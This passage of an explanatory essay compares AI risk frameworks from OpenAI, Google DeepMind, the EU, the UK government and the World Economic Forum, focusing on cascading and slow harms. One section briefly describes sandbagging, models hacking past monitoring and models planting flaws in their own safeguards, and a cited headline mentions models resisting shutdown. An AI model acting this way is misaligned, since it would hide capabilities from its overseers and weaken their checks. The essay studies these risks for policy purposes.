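Three capabilities meet all five: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research so much that people might lose control of the result. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

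These criteria determine which risks get onto the list, but don't rank them. Probability barely matters, beyond the requirement that a route to harm be plausible. This makes sense for safety tests, since deciding that a model shouldn't help with a bioweapon attack doesn't require knowing the exact odds of one. But a risk's absence from the list is weak evidence that its expected impact is small.

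A risk can stay off OpenAI's main list because it is hard to measure, however bad it would be. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, but it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. It therefore puts both in a second group, called research categories, for capabilities that might cause or contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for the main list.

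Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The company handles political manipulation by setting usage rules and investigating misuse.

Suppose AI-written propaganda slowly destroys public trust, and a government later fails to contain a pandemic because people ignore its advice. The propaganda would probably fail several of OpenAI's criteria, because its harm builds up over years, propaganda existed before 2021, and tests of a single model can't measure trust across a country. The pandemic deaths might easily be severe enough, but a reviewer who considered only the propaganda's direct effects wouldn't count them.

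The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would meet the criteria a little better. It would be severe and might be irreversible, so the last criterion wouldn't exclude it just for being slow. But it would be very hard to measure by testing one model, because it depends on how a whole economy uses AI.

OpenAI considers how a small failure could spread through its own safeguards, but it largely leaves cascades through society to others. According to its framework, a model able to hack its way past monitoring could weaken the company's protection against every other risk. Two of the five research categories are based on the same reasoning. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. This may harm nobody directly, but it could hide a harmful capability. The other covers models that undermine their own safeguards, for example by planting flaws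 in the safeguards' code.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that partly date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring adds about 20% to the company's computing costs. The existing thresholds still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, that model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

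A scheme that ignores most cascades can therefore still have large effects on the risks it covers. The Free Press Journal reports that the company had already held back its largest planned training run because of Astra's hacking ability. Protecting power grids from such a model is one of the few causes that both camps in the dispute could support, since a grid attack is severe in itself and could lead to something worse.

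### Two developers disagree about manipulation

Google DeepMind's framework similarly sets critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a greater risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outline of the April 2026 version, puts misuse in one group of risks and misalignment and AI research in another.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse, next to cyberattacks and weapons. The company added it in September 2025, five months after OpenAI left persuasion out of its own framework. Google DeepMind's framework defines the risk as models with manipulative powers that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).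 The company told Axios it had developed new tests for this, some with human participants.

The two companies may largely agree on the facts but apply different tests. OpenAI asks whether persuasion itself meets a high threshold for severe harm, whereas Google DeepMind's definition covers large changes in what people believe and do, which could happen well before any deaths. Google DeepMind's list is therefore more likely to cover the first step of a cascade that runs through public opinion. However, it covers only powerfully manipulative models, and millions of mildly misleading answers from ordinary models could do similar damage without any model meeting that definition.

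Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". Taken literally, that would put a very unlikely disaster ahead of a likely one half as bad. In practice, the company also assesses how much risk remains after it adds protections and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In April 2026, it added another set of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, in some areas.

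### Lower thresholds in law

OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a much lower threshold. It covers any foreseeable and significant risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how the company meets California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice.

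The table compares these thresholds. The last column divides the financial figure by the number of deaths to give the loss that is, in effect, equal to one death under each scheme. The calculation for the first OpenAI row assumes 2,000 deaths and $200 billion.

| Threshold | Deaths | Financial loss | Loss equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament | More than 800 million | None | – |
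| Expert survey, catastrophic harm | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |

Whether an event counts as catastrophic or severe depends on whose threshold is used. A financial crash that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic under the survey's definition but would fall short of OpenAI's older definition of severe harm. An attack that killed 5,000 people would meet both of OpenAI's definitions but not the survey's, unless it also did enough damage of another kind.

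The words "materially contribute" could cover some cascades. If a model helped start a chain of failures that killed 60 people, its role might count even though the last step was a hospital losing power. But the threshold applies to a "single incident", which excludes harm that accumulates slowly. AI-assisted fraud could cost far more than $1 billion across thousands of separate scams without ever reaching the threshold.

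OpenAI also lists manipulation now because of the law. Its newer framework covers four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has defined risk levels only for the other three. It still thinks that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend on who uses a model and how widely their messages spread, but the company could then discover a problem only after the harm has begun.

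The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) lists these four categories for developers to assess. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it must also look for other risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code includes the potential to compound or trigger other risks among the features that can help make a risk systemic.

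The code therefore comes closer than the developers' own criteria to addressing cascades. A company that took this part seriously would consider whether false information from its model could weaken a country's response to an emergency. It would struggle to answer, because developers know very little about the state of hospitals, banks or public trust. Regulators can also check a company's work on the four named risks much more easily than its open-ended search for others, so companies will probably put most of their effort into those four.

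### Sudden risks and slow ones

Governments can assess risks beyond those of a single model. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026 to review the evidence for policymakers in many countries. The report groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. It also discusses how to make societies more resilient.

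The report doesn't rank the risks or estimate their expected impact. This avoids false precision where the evidence is weak, and it keeps attention on slow harms as well as loss of control. A minister choosing between the two grants would learn what researchers know about each danger, but would have to compare the dangers alone. The report can describe how one harm might lead to another, but not how often that would happen.

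The UK government scores only some risks. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are distinct events such as a flood, a pandemic or the failure of the electricity network. Officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario for each and rate its likelihood and impact. A separate process covers chronic risks, which wear down the economy or national security over a long time, and the government published an analysis of them in 2025. The 2023 register classed AI as a chronic risk but noted that it could also affect acute risks.

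This division has a practical purpose, because emergency planners need to know how many hospital beds a disaster would require, and a slow decline in trust has no date or number of casualties. The division also resembles the two kinds of oversight that Kasirzadeh proposed, although she wanted findings to be shared between them.

Keeping two separate lists works poorly when a risk on one list worsens a risk on the other. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a cyberattack on power grids is an acute risk, while the distrust that prevents recovery is a chronic one. Officials would score the cyberattack using one scenario, and they would have to decide whether it hits a healthy society or an already weakened one. The government recognises that chronic risks can make acute ones more likely or more serious. To reflect this in the scores, it could rate the same blackout twice, once with today's level of public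 trust and once with a much lower level. The difference would be a first estimate of how much the loss of trust matters.

The register rates events one at a time, so it also has the limits that Cox found in scoring systems generally. Its reasonable worst cases deliberately leave out the most extreme possibilities, which suits planning for ordinary emergencies but makes the register a poor guide to extinction risk.

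### A map of connections

The World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report 2026 includes a map of how risks influence one another, which most of the other rankings lack. It draws on a survey of more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and civil society. They rated the severity of a long list of global risks over two years and over ten, and said which risks they thought would lead to others.

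Respondents ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th over two years and fifth over ten. They ranked false information, a separate entry, second over two years and fourth over ten. Because AI produces a growing share of false information, the AI entry's two-year rank may understate how much respondents worried about AI in the short term.

The map can partly correct for this by showing links between separate entries. Respondents considered inequality the most connected risk for the second year in a row, so a lesser AI harm that worsens inequality would look important on the map even if its own ranking were low. A cascading lesser harm would be easier to notice on this map than in any of the other schemes.

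But the links record what respondents believe. Many respondents can make the same mistake, especially if they have read the same news, and a link that people often talk about may be weaker than one they have never considered. A link also doesn't give the two probabilities needed to calculate a knock-on effect. Inequality could have many links that each barely raise the chance of an existential catastrophe, while a risk with fewer links, such as an engineered pandemic, raises it a great deal.

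Forecasters could test the most important links by estimating, for example, the chance of a major war by 2035 if unemployment doubles and the chance if it doesn't. Some of these forecasts would resolve within a few years, and researchers could then check whether the people who drew the links had judged their strength correctly.
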